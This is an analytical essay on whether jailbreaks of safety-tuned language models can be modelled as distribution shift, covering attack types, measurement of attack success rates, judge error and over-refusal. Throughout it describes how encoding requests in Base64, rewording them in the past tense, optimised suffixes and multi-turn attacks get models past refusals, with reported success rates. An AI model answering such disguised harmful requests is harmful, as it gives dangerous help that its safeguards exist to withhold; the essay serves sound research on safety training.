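# Whether adversarial prompts can be modelled as distribution shift in safety-tuned language models

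## Safety tuning, adversarial prompts and distribution shift

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost any request, but their developers train them to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon or committing fraud. An adversarial prompt, usually called a jailbreak, is an input that someone writes or searches for to get an answer the developers trained the model to refuse. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT appeared on social media soon after its release in 2022, and *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, still describes language models as highly susceptible to them.

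One common explanation for jailbreaks is distribution shift, the statistical term for a difference between the mix of inputs a system was trained on and the mix it later receives. Systems often do worse after such a shift. On this explanation, a jailbreak works because the prompt differs from those the developers used to teach refusal, so the refusal does not carry over. Whether this explanation is right depends on how models learn to refuse, what attackers do to their prompts, and what counts as a distribution shift.

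### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a model in stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document these stages in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, because they released the data and the intermediate versions of their model along with the final one. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. The model processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to improve its prediction of each next token. Two shorter stages follow. The first uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and the second uses 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. The model can then continue a text in almost any style, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

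Post-training includes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to do what the user asks, and safety tuning, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The two can share a method and even a dataset. Olmo 3's post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example prompts with good answers, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they meet some standard.

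The simplest form of safety tuning adds refusals to the fine-tuning examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad \mathcal{D} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{general}} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example answer and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when each token of the example answer is probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}$ holds ordinary requests with helpful answers, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$ holds harmful requests with refusals. A refusal enters the formula in the same way as any other answer to imitate, and the formula has no term for prompts outside $\mathcal{D}$.

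Safety tuning depends heavily on generalisation. People can phrase a harmful request in endlessly many ways, so developers show the model a limited set and rely on it to refuse similar requests it has never seen, which it often does. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* credits Bianchi and colleagues (2023) with the finding that refusals need to make up only about 5% of the tuning examples for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

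Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. In an experiment in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse harmful political requests. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%. The effect extended well beyond politics, as unsafe answers on a broader collection of harmful prompts fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the model's refusal rate on harmless questions from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, also rose from 2% to 74%. These figures come from one way of generating the training data and one point in training, and other data mixes gave different trade-offs.

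Outsiders can rarely check what a commercial model's safety tuning covered. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares several officially released models and finds that their refusals vary widely. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, for example, complied with roughly 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful prompts. The developers had not published their alignment data, so the comparison could not show why the models differed. Without that data, the distribution-shift explanation is hard to test, because it is partly a claim about what the tuning data left out.

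### The main kinds of attack

Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak as a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ that turns a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$, which the model would normally refuse, into a new prompt $P_j = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$. The attack succeeds if the model's response to $P_j$ fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. The response has to be compared with the original request because the transformation may have made that request unrecognisable in $P_j$.

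A jailbreak succeeds only if the model answers the request, so getting past the refusal is not enough. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sort responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, which include a response that explains how to make a bath bomb when the user asked for a bomb. They also contrast jailbreaks with older research on adversarial examples, in which an attacker alters an input so that a system makes an error. A jailbreaker usually wants the model to perform competently, using an ability that safety tuning was supposed to hold back.

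Surveys divide the attacks up differently. Xu and colleagues use seven types based on mechanism, while Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, begin with how much of the model's inner workings the attacker can see. Most attacks fall under one of these headings or combine several:

- Role play: the prompt gives the model a character to play or sets the request inside a story.
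- Rewording: the attacker, often with the help of a second language model, puts the same request in other words.
- Translation and encoding: the request arrives in another language, in a cipher, or in a computer encoding such as Base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols.
- Optimised suffixes: a search program appends a string of tokens to the request and keeps replacing tokens to make a compliant answer more probable.
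- Many random variants: a program submits the request again and again with small random changes to its characters.
- Multi-turn conversations: the attacker leads up to the request over several exchanges, each of which may look harmless.

The best-known suffix method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs the model's parameters for its search, though Yi and colleagues report that the resulting suffixes also work on some models whose parameters are secret. Most other methods need only a chat window. Many are also adaptive, meaning the attacker reads the model's response and uses it to choose the next prompt.

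A GCG suffix tends to read as gibberish and has high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, whereas a role-play prompt can be ordinary English throughout. So it is not obvious that "unlike the training data" describes both, or that it means the same thing for each.

### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests, not attempts. If an attacker makes twenty attempts at a request and one works, the request normally counts as a success.

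The number of attempts therefore strongly affects the measured success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, which is 98% when $p$ is 1% and $K$ is 392. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. Their method drew 392 responses to each request and picked out the most promising one, while only one was drawn for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two percentages measure different things and cannot show which attack is better.

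The choice of who or what judges answers as harmful can also greatly affect an attack's measured success rate. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so researchers use another language model or a simple set of rules as the judge. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, ran one rewording attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate was 88% with GPT-4 as judge, 65% with Llama-3 70B and 73% with a rule-based check.

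A little algebra shows how judges can produce such gaps. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time for each. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms for the first model and mostly missed harm for the second. Knowing a judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a spurious difference between models.

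Real judges may be much worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels for answers that attacks had drawn from four open models. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better on average than guessing. People labelled only answers that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, so plain refusals, which are easy to judge, were mostly absent, and accuracy over everything a model outputs would presumably be higher. But only flagged answers count towards an attack's success rate. In one comparison, the attack that submits many random variants appeared to be the strongest, but it was the weakest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

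Benchmarks can also include requests that aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that a published benchmark treats as harmful. They found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so careful studies also report the over-refusal rate. An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the judge, the number of attempts and the set of requests used in the test.

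### What distribution shift means

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its old mail, nearly all of which is in English. Each email is an input $x$, and its correct label $y$ is either "spam" or "wanted". A distribution specifies how probable each pair of input and label is. We call the distribution of the training mail $p$ and that of the mail the filter receives later $q$. The support of $p$ is the set of inputs with nonzero probability under $p$. The density ratio, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, is how many times as common an input is in the later mail as in the training mail.

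Now the company opens an office in Lisbon, and Portuguese emails go from 1% of the mail to 40%. If the mix of emails within each language stays the same, the density ratio is 40 for Portuguese emails and about 0.6 for English ones. If the filter misclassifies 2% of English emails and 30% of Portuguese ones, its overall error rate rises from about 2.3% to 13.2%, even though the filter hasn't changed. This is covariate shift. The inputs occur with new frequencies, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but the correct label for any given email stays the same, so $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$.

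Covariate shift is often manageable. The average loss on the new mail equals the average loss on the old mail after weighting each email by its density ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)]$$

An engineer who knows the ratios can thus use old, labelled mail to predict how well the filter will work in Lisbon, or to retrain it. But this works only if the support of $p$ includes everything that can occur under $q$. If the training mail contained no Portuguese, the ratio has a zero in its denominator, and reweighting English emails cannot show how the filter handles Portuguese. Its performance on Portuguese then depends on whether what it learned from English carries over.

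Two other changes are easy to confuse with this one. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so $q(y) \neq p(y)$ and $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. For example, spam might grow from a fifth of the mail to half while the kind of spam stays the same. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, so $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$. This happens when staff who used to want a supplier's newsletter now regard it as spam.

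Each of these shifts has a counterpart for chatbots. A request for bomb-making instructions still calls for a refusal when it is encoded in Base64, so an encoding attack looks like covariate shift, perhaps to prompts outside the support of the safety-tuning data. A surge of malicious users would cause label shift, and a developer causes concept shift by changing the rules on what the model may answer. Shift can also affect the judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes their errors to it, arguing that attacks distort a model's output and that judges are not usually validated on such text.

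Wei and colleagues consider it plausible that Base64 jailbreaks work because the inputs are unlike the model's training data, but for other attacks they propose a different mechanism, a conflict between the goals of training. The distribution-shift explanation combines three claims. The descriptive claim is that attacks change the distribution of prompts. The causal claim is that this change makes the model fail, which does not follow from the descriptive claim, since a prompt can be statistically unusual and succeed for an unrelated reason. The formal claim is that the theory of distributional robustness, which deals with training systems to perform well across a set of possible distributions, can bound the failures. This would not follow even if the causal claim were true, because a bound also requires someone to specify in advance which distributions an attacker might produce.

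## Shifted relative to which distribution?

A prompt is "out of distribution" only relative to a reference distribution, meaning some set of prompts with their frequencies. In the spam example the reference was obvious, because the filter had one training set. A language model has at least three plausible references: the text of its pretraining, the prompts of its safety tuning, and the messages its users ordinarily send. The same jailbreak can be common in one and absent from another.

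### Three reference distributions

Pretraining text is the broadest of the three, and few attacks look new compared with it. Past-tense questions are common on the web, and a model that can decode Base64 presumably learned to do so from examples there. A suffix found by automated search is more likely to be new, but this is hard to check. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, points out that training corpora are so large that it is difficult to say precisely what a model has not seen. Most developers also don't publish their corpora.

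Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a very small model only on simple stories generated by GPT-4. They expected these stories to contain no typos, so a misspelled story was outside the training distribution almost by construction. For Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model whose training data they did not control, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Their score for how unusual a prompt is rises when the prompt activates features that are rare in the autoencoder's training data, a collection of user chats. A high score therefore means that a prompt is unusual for a user chat, not necessarily that it is unlike anything in Llama's pretraining data.

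The safety-tuning prompts are a much narrower reference, and arguably the most relevant one, because the model learned to refuse by training on them. Researchers can control this reference if they do the tuning themselves. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) limited the training data of its comparison models to direct harmful requests and harmless ones, so that the jailbreaks in the test were out of distribution by design. Other tuning sets contain jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used the public Tülu 3 data and had to drop some benchmark prompts from its test because Tülu 3 already included them, among jailbreaks gathered from the wild. A well-known role-play prompt may therefore be in distribution for a model tuned on that data.

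For a developer who wants to spot attacks as they arrive, the most relevant reference distribution is everyday traffic. Encoded requests are presumably rare in it, but so are many harmless prompts, such as a pasted error log or a question in a language with few speakers. This distribution also changes over time, because a jailbreak that circulates on social media becomes part of the traffic.

Even a distribution over prompts may be too simple a reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, argues that a language model's target distribution includes inputs, goals and the form of the interaction. In a multi-turn attack, for example, each message may be ordinary while the sequence is unusual, so whether the attack counts as shifted depends on whether the reference consists of single messages or whole conversations.

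### The dispute over past-tense requests

Two papers appear to disagree about whether past-tense prompts are out of distribution. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that models often answer harmful requests rewritten in the past tense, and they believe the main reason is that such requests are out of distribution compared with the refusal examples used for fine-tuning. They had not seen the developers' tuning data, and inferred this partly because a model learned to refuse past-tense requests once they added examples to its fine-tuning. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) calls the same prompts "in-distribution exploits".

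The contradiction mostly disappears once we identify each paper's reference distribution. Hu and colleagues use the distribution of natural language, $q$, in which the past tense is common. In their introduction, they also describe these prompts as lying "just outside the distribution observed during training", which is close to Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view.

The choice of distribution still affects how one groups the attacks. Hu and colleagues call a prompt data-specific if it is likely to precede a harmful answer in natural language, and they expect such prompts to work on many models because the models learned from much of the same text. A prompt is model-specific if it is likely to draw a harmful answer from one particular model but not under $q$, and they put most optimised suffixes in this group. Past-tense requests are therefore inside $q$ and suffixes are outside it or nearly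 so, but both are outside the distribution of a tuning set of plain requests. This is why they propose training on prompts sampled from an approximation of $q$.

But $q$ is an idealisation, because no available sample of natural language can determine how probable a given request is. Almost any fluent sentence also has some probability under $q$, so being "in distribution" in this sense is weak evidence that a model has learned to handle a prompt.

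### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what a change in the mix of prompts can and cannot explain. Suppose every harmful request is plain, in the past tense, or encoded. The failure rate for each kind is the share of those requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

| Kind of request | Share of safety tuning, $p$ | Share of attack, $q$ | Density ratio, $q/p$ | Failure rate |
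|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99% | 0% | 0 | 1% |
| Past tense | 1% | 50% | 50 | 60% |
| Encoded | 0% | 50% | undefined | 80% |

(Here $q$ is the attacker's mix, not natural language.) The average failure rates are

$$\text{safety-tuning mix: } 0.99(0.01) + 0.01(0.60) = 1.59\%$$

$$\text{attack mix: } 0.50(0.60) + 0.50(0.80) = 70\%$$

The average rose by a factor of 44 although nothing in the model changed.

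Reweighting test results from the safety-tuning mix, as in the spam example, can predict only part of the 70%. Statisticians call this method importance weighting, and *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) credits it to Shimodaira (2000). Plain requests get a weight of 0 and past-tense requests a weight of 50, so the prediction is $0.01 \times 50 \times 0.60 = 30\%$. It misses the other 40 points because the test contains no encoded requests to weight. Even the 30% would be unreliable in practice, because a test of 1,000 prompts would include only about ten in the past tense, and the whole estimate would depend on them.

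The shortfall is an instance of a general result. Fang, Lu and colleagues prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) that importance weighting always underestimates the test loss when some test inputs lie outside the training support and the loss is positive everywhere. They correct this by collecting labelled examples from the test distribution and using those outside the training support directly. Here, that would mean finding some encoded requests and checking how the model responds.

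The reference could instead be user traffic, with the model and the attack unchanged. If harmful requests in that traffic are 90% plain, 9% past tense and 1% encoded, the density ratios are 0, about 5.6 and 50. All three are defined, and importance weighting gives exactly 70%. Whether an attack lies outside the reference distribution's support, and so whether old data can predict its effect, depends on both the reference and the attack.

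One can also ask how much of the rise each kind of change accounts for. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance into three parts by way of a shared distribution, made up of inputs that are common both before and after the shift. In the example, with safety tuning as the reference again, the only shared kind is the past-tense request, with a failure rate of 60%. The calculation is then

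$$70\% - 1.59\% = \underbrace{(60\% - 1.59\%)}_{\text{hard but familiar prompts}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{changed answers}} + \underbrace{(70\% - 60\%)}_{\text{rare or unseen prompts}}$$

The method attributes 58.4 points to hard prompts that the model had seen and only 10 to unseen ones, even though the model fails most often on encoded requests. This is because the method compares encoded requests with past-tense requests rather than plain ones. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between these two parts can be somewhat arbitrary. The middle term is zero because the example assumes that the right answers and the failure rate for each kind of prompt stay the same. A real attacker could raise the failure rate for past-tense requests by picking the ones that work best.

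We assumed the failure rates of 60% and 80%. The arithmetic doesn't explain them, and it would be the same whatever their cause. Perhaps the model fails on past-tense requests because it saw so few during tuning, or because it has learned that questions about the past are usually harmless. It might fail on encoded requests because refusal doesn't carry over to them, or because the instruction to decode them competes with its training to refuse.

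### What would count as evidence for each claim

The descriptive claim, that attacks change the distribution of prompts, is true but rules out very little, because any sender's prompts will differ in distribution from the reference unless they happen to reproduce its mix. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, contrasts jailbreaks with more natural shifts, such as using a network trained on one hospital's X-rays at another hospital, but still counts jailbreaks as a distribution shift.

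The claim becomes testable once someone names a reference distribution and a way to measure the difference. One way is to train a classifier to tell attack prompts from reference prompts, much as Cai and colleagues do to estimate their shared distribution. If a good classifier can tell them apart, that supports the claim for that attack and reference. If it does no better than guessing, it has detected no shift. The clearest counterexample would be an attacker who sends ordinary requests in their ordinary proportions and waits for one to get past the safety training.

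The causal claim, that the change makes the model fail, requires evidence from an intervention or a careful comparison. The best support would be an experiment that adds one kind of prompt to the tuning data, changes nothing else, and finds that failures fall mainly for that kind. Frequent failures on prompts that the tuning data covered well would count against the claim. So would reliable refusals of prompts that it didn't cover, since these would mean that unfamiliarity alone doesn't make a model fail.

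Chang and colleagues compared models with the same training data. They started from 75 small models, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. They then made two safety-tuned versions of each model, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150. For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they measured how often each model failed to refuse, and then correlated these rates between models.

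Pairs of models from the same pretraining run had nearly identical weaknesses, with an average correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models pretrained on the same data in separate runs, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, for models pretrained on different data. Among models pretrained on the same data in separate runs, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in just 27% of pairs.

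These results count against any version of the causal claim in which a prompt's distance from the training data determines whether it works. Two models trained on the same data are equally far from every prompt, yet they fail on noticeably different ones. Still, 0.811 is a high correlation, so unfamiliarity could explain much of what the models have in common. The pretraining data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about 49% of the variation, although the uncertainty interval ran from 12% to 70%. The models had at most a billion parameters, and the measure was refusal, not whether an answer was harmful.

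The evidence for the formal claim that robustness theory can bound the failures would be a theorem and a set of distributions specified before the attack. The claim fails if real attacks fall outside the set or if the bound is too loose to be useful. Suppose the developer in the worked example knows the failure rates for plain and past-tense requests but not for encoded ones. Against an even mix of past-tense and encoded requests, the failure rate could be anything from 30% to 80%. If the attacker is free to send only encoded requests, the upper bound rises to 100%, which is trivially true of any model.

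### The argument from deployment

Plaut also gives a more general reason to think that distribution shift lies behind many safety failures. He presents it as a simplified argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. If the system had behaved badly in training, its developer would not have deployed it.
2. The developer did deploy it, so it did not behave badly in training.
3. It behaves badly in deployment.
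4. So the bad behaviour is likely due to differences between training and deployment.

The first premise is doubtful for language models. Plaut allows that a developer may find a problem and deem it acceptable, and published results suggest that either this is common or testing is poor. Andriushchenko and Flammarion sent plain harmful requests to eight models and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Four models never gave a harmful answer, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so for 1% of requests, Phi-3-Mini for 6% and R2D2, a research model, for 23%. Hu and colleagues sampled several answers to each unaltered request and got at least one harmful answer for 33% of requests with Llama 3 8B and 27% with Qwen2.5 14B. These failures all occurred on plain requests, which are the core of what safety tuning is supposed to cover.

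The second step has a gap, as Plaut also acknowledges, because a failure may be too rare to show up before release. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a developer who tries 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. With ten million similar requests after release, we should expect about a thousand failures. Failures can therefore first appear after release simply because there are more prompts, even if the mix of prompts is unchanged.

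"Training" is ambiguous too. Nothing in pretraining rewards a refusal, so it makes little sense to say that the model behaved well during pretraining. The argument is plausible only if "training" means safety tuning and the tests that go with it, so the argument needs a reference distribution as much as the descriptive claim does.

Even if we grant the premises, the conclusion is weak, because training and deployment differ in countless ways and the argument doesn't identify which difference matters. Models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Plaut lists further exceptions less related to jailbreaks, such as privacy problems and harm from interactions between agents that are each safe on their own. He claims only that distribution shift is one useful lens for AI safety. I think the argument supports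 that claim. It gives us a reason to look for a difference between training and deployment, but it can't show that a difference caused any particular jailbreak to work.

### Does rewording change the right answer?

Under covariate shift, the right answer to each prompt stays fixed, but a reworded prompt is a different input and may have a different right answer from the original. Researchers must therefore also assume that the two prompts share a right answer before they can count an answer to the reworded one as a failure. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) makes this assumption explicit, describing a jailbreak as a failure of invariance in which the harmful intent is unchanged and only the surface form differs. The researchers therefore train a model to give the jailbroken version the same refusal as the direct request.

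This seems right for encodings but is less clear for a change of tense. Someone who asks how wartime forgers copied ration books may be a history student, and a good answer would describe the trade and how the authorities fought it. A model should refuse to explain how to forge an identity card today. An attacker can use the historical question as a cover for the practical one, but not every historical question is a disguised request.

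Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the future tense worked less well than the past, and offered two hypotheses. One is that the tuning data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, which would fit the distribution-shift account. The other is that models may treat questions about the past as more benign. In that case, a model could answer harmful past-tense questions even if its tuning data included many past-tense questions, because it mistakes requests for instructions for questions about history.

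Results from OpenAI's o1 models gave some support to the second hypothesis. In successful attacks, the summaries of their reasoning described the request as potentially harmful, but the models often answered anyway because it referred to history. Many answers were also what Andriushchenko and Flammarion call "dual-use", such as general advice on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself. The judges counted some of these as successful attacks, though a few may have been reasonable answers to the question the model actually received.

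Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that the right answer stay the same when a prompt is reworded. They instead require that the model never produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. This works well for a usable recipe, which is dangerous regardless of the question's tense. But in an evaluation, the judge still has to decide which content is harmful. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the scoring rule and the judge as part of a benchmark's distribution. On that view, switching to a stricter judge can cause concept shift, because the right answer to a prompt can change while the prompt stays the same.

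The kind of shift also depends on how we describe the prompts. If a developer sorts them only by topic, the relation between topic and right response has changed, because questions about forgery always called for refusal in the tuning data and now sometimes call for an answer. If the description also includes whether the user wants history or instructions, the relation between description and right response can stay the same while the proportions of the two kinds of request change. A developer who overlooks this distinction and trains the model to refuse every past-tense question about crime may stop the attack, but the model will also refuse the history student.

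## Prompts that safety tuning did not cover

The causal claim is most plausible for prompts that a model understands but that its developers never taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues use the term "mismatched generalization" for failures on inputs that are out of distribution for the safety-training data but within the scope of the pretraining corpus. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety tuning does, so a model can have abilities that its refusals don't cover.

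Both halves of the definition matter. A string of random characters is also far from the safety-training data, but it gets no harmful answer because the model can't tell what the user wants. For a given kind of prompt, we can write the attack success rate roughly as

$$\text{success rate} = u\,(1-r),$$

where $u$ is the share of requests that the model understands and $r$ is the share of those that it refuses. Disguising a request can lower both numbers. The attack works when $r$ falls a lot and $u$ stays high.

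### The Base64 experiments

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests. They took 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted the other 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. The developers had used such examples to inform their safety training, so these requests should have been among the best covered. When the requests were written in plain English, GPT-4 answered one and Claude none. When the researchers encoded them in Base64 and asked for answers in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 and Claude 12.

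Wei and colleagues also report that encoding the input matters more than encoding the output, but their counts barely support this. GPT-4 answered three requests and Claude none when only the input was encoded. When only the output was encoded, GPT-4 answered two and Claude one. Encoding both had a much larger effect than encoding either alone, and this result is clearer. If the prompt's strangeness explained everything, encoding the input should have been nearly enough. Wei and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses also depends on what it has written so far. A half-finished Base64 answer is presumably another kind of text in which the model was never trained to refuse.

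They then used a second set of 317 requests, all generated by GPT-4 and refused by both GPT-4 and Claude in plain form. They didn't look at this set until they had collected the responses, so they couldn't have fitted their attacks to it. But they ran only their three strongest attacks on it, and Base64 alone wasn't one of them. Two of the three combined Base64 with instructions that put the model's objectives in conflict, and GPT-4 and Claude answered between 86% and 93% of the requests under these two attacks. The larger test therefore shows that the combined attacks work on new requests, but not how much the encoding contributed.

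Wei and colleagues had no access to the safety-training data, but they thought it probably contained nothing as unnatural as Base64 instructions. They acknowledge that their evidence for both proposed failure modes is indirect.

### Does scale widen the gap?

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to only one of the 32 Base64 requests, and its responses to 29 of them were unclear. The low number of harmful answers came from its apparent inability to read the encoding, not from greater safety. In the formula above, $u$ was close to zero. GPT-4 could read Base64, so $u$ was higher, but its refusals did not increase enough to match.

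Wei and colleagues argue from this that scaling alone won't solve the problem and may make it worse. A larger model trained on more text can follow instructions in more formats, but its refusals won't necessarily extend to each new one. Their example was ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which GPT-4 couldn't read reliably but a successor might. GPT-4 gave five harmful answers to ROT13 requests, refused seven and responded unclearly to 20. Without the unclear responses, it answered 5 of 12, or 42%, compared with 34% for Base64. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that ROT13's low overall success rate of 16% came more from GPT-4's trouble reading the cipher than from its refusals.

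*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* proposes "safety-capability parity" as a remedy: a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

The argument concerns scale alone, though, and developers can also change the safety training. By 2024, several well-known disguises had stopped working on newer models. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, compared 11 attacks on six models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Four of the attacks had these success rates:

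| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cipher | 44.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Request rewritten as code | 67% | 70.5% | 2% | 39.5% | 46% | 66% |
| Related questions over several turns | 78.5% | 84.5% | 60% | 78.5% | 79% | 85.5% |

GPT-4o is presumably at least as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo at reading foreign languages, so the fall from 64% to 0% must come mostly from better refusals. Scale therefore doesn't have to widen the gap. But rewriting a request as code, which is also a change of format, still worked on most of the models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar pattern with optimised suffixes from an earlier study, which succeeded for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. They concluded that developers patch known attacks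 while new ones continue to work. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the rates changed so quickly between them that the figures are a poor guide to models in 2026.

### The past-tense experiment

Rewording a request in the past tense changes it much less than encoding it in Base64. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this rewording on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each request up to 20 times and used GPT-4 as the main judge of whether an attempt succeeded. The attack succeeded for 88% of the requests on GPT-4o. Repetition explains only part of that rate, because a single attempt succeeded for 57% of the requests, compared with 1% for direct requests.

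The other rates ranged from 27% for Llama-3 8B, which had a system prompt that encouraged refusals, to 98% for R2D2. R2D2's developers had trained it specifically to resist GCG suffixes, but that training evidently didn't protect it against requests put in a different tense.

Success also depended on the subject. The attack almost always worked for hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more telltale words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. If so, the attack's success depends more on whether rewording removes those words than on how closely the prompt resembles the tuning data overall.

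They then tested the causal claim by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything, varying the number of these while keeping the number of refusals fixed. They tested the tuned models on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

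| Share of past-tense refusals in the mix | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 74% was measured on all 100 requests and the tuned models' rates on only the 50 held out, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. The model refused harmful past-tense questions for requests it had not seen during tuning, so it had learned something general about them. It also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Llama-3 8B had an over-refusal rate of 19% and still failed on 27% of the past-tense attacks, so an over-refusal rate of 22% with 0% of attacks succeeding is not an unreasonable trade-off.

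The experiment shows that covering this kind of prompt in training is enough to fix this failure, but it is weaker evidence about the cause because no comparison model received the same number of ordinary, present-tense refusals. Part of the improvement could come from a greater readiness to refuse anything suspicious, and the rise in over-refusal supports this explanation. But when refusals made up 2% of the training mix, the attack success rate fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only three, which is hard to explain by general caution.

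Even a better control would not show why the model failed, because examples of refusing past-tense questions should help whether such questions were unfamiliar or the model treated them as harmless history.

A more revealing experiment would add to the training data harmless past-tense questions with helpful answers, which would make the past tense more familiar without teaching the model to refuse anything. The attack should become less effective if unfamiliarity is the problem, but it might become more effective if the model treats questions about the past as harmless. If the extra questions made no difference, that would support the narrower causal claim that the model likely needs examples of refusing this kind of prompt, however familiar the prompt is.

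### Tenses and languages

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the attack in the future tense, it was less effective on all eight of their main models. The success rate was 61% on GPT-4o, 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 88%, 74% and 53% for the past tense. (Their appendix prints the past-tense rewriting instructions in place of the future-tense ones, presumably by mistake, so readers can't check how the future requests were produced.)

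Unfamiliarity can explain this gap only if the safety-tuning data contained more harmful requests about the future than about the past. Counting both kinds of request in public tuning data, such as Olmo 3's, would test this. If they were equally rare but the gap remained, a better explanation would be that models treat questions about the past as more benign.

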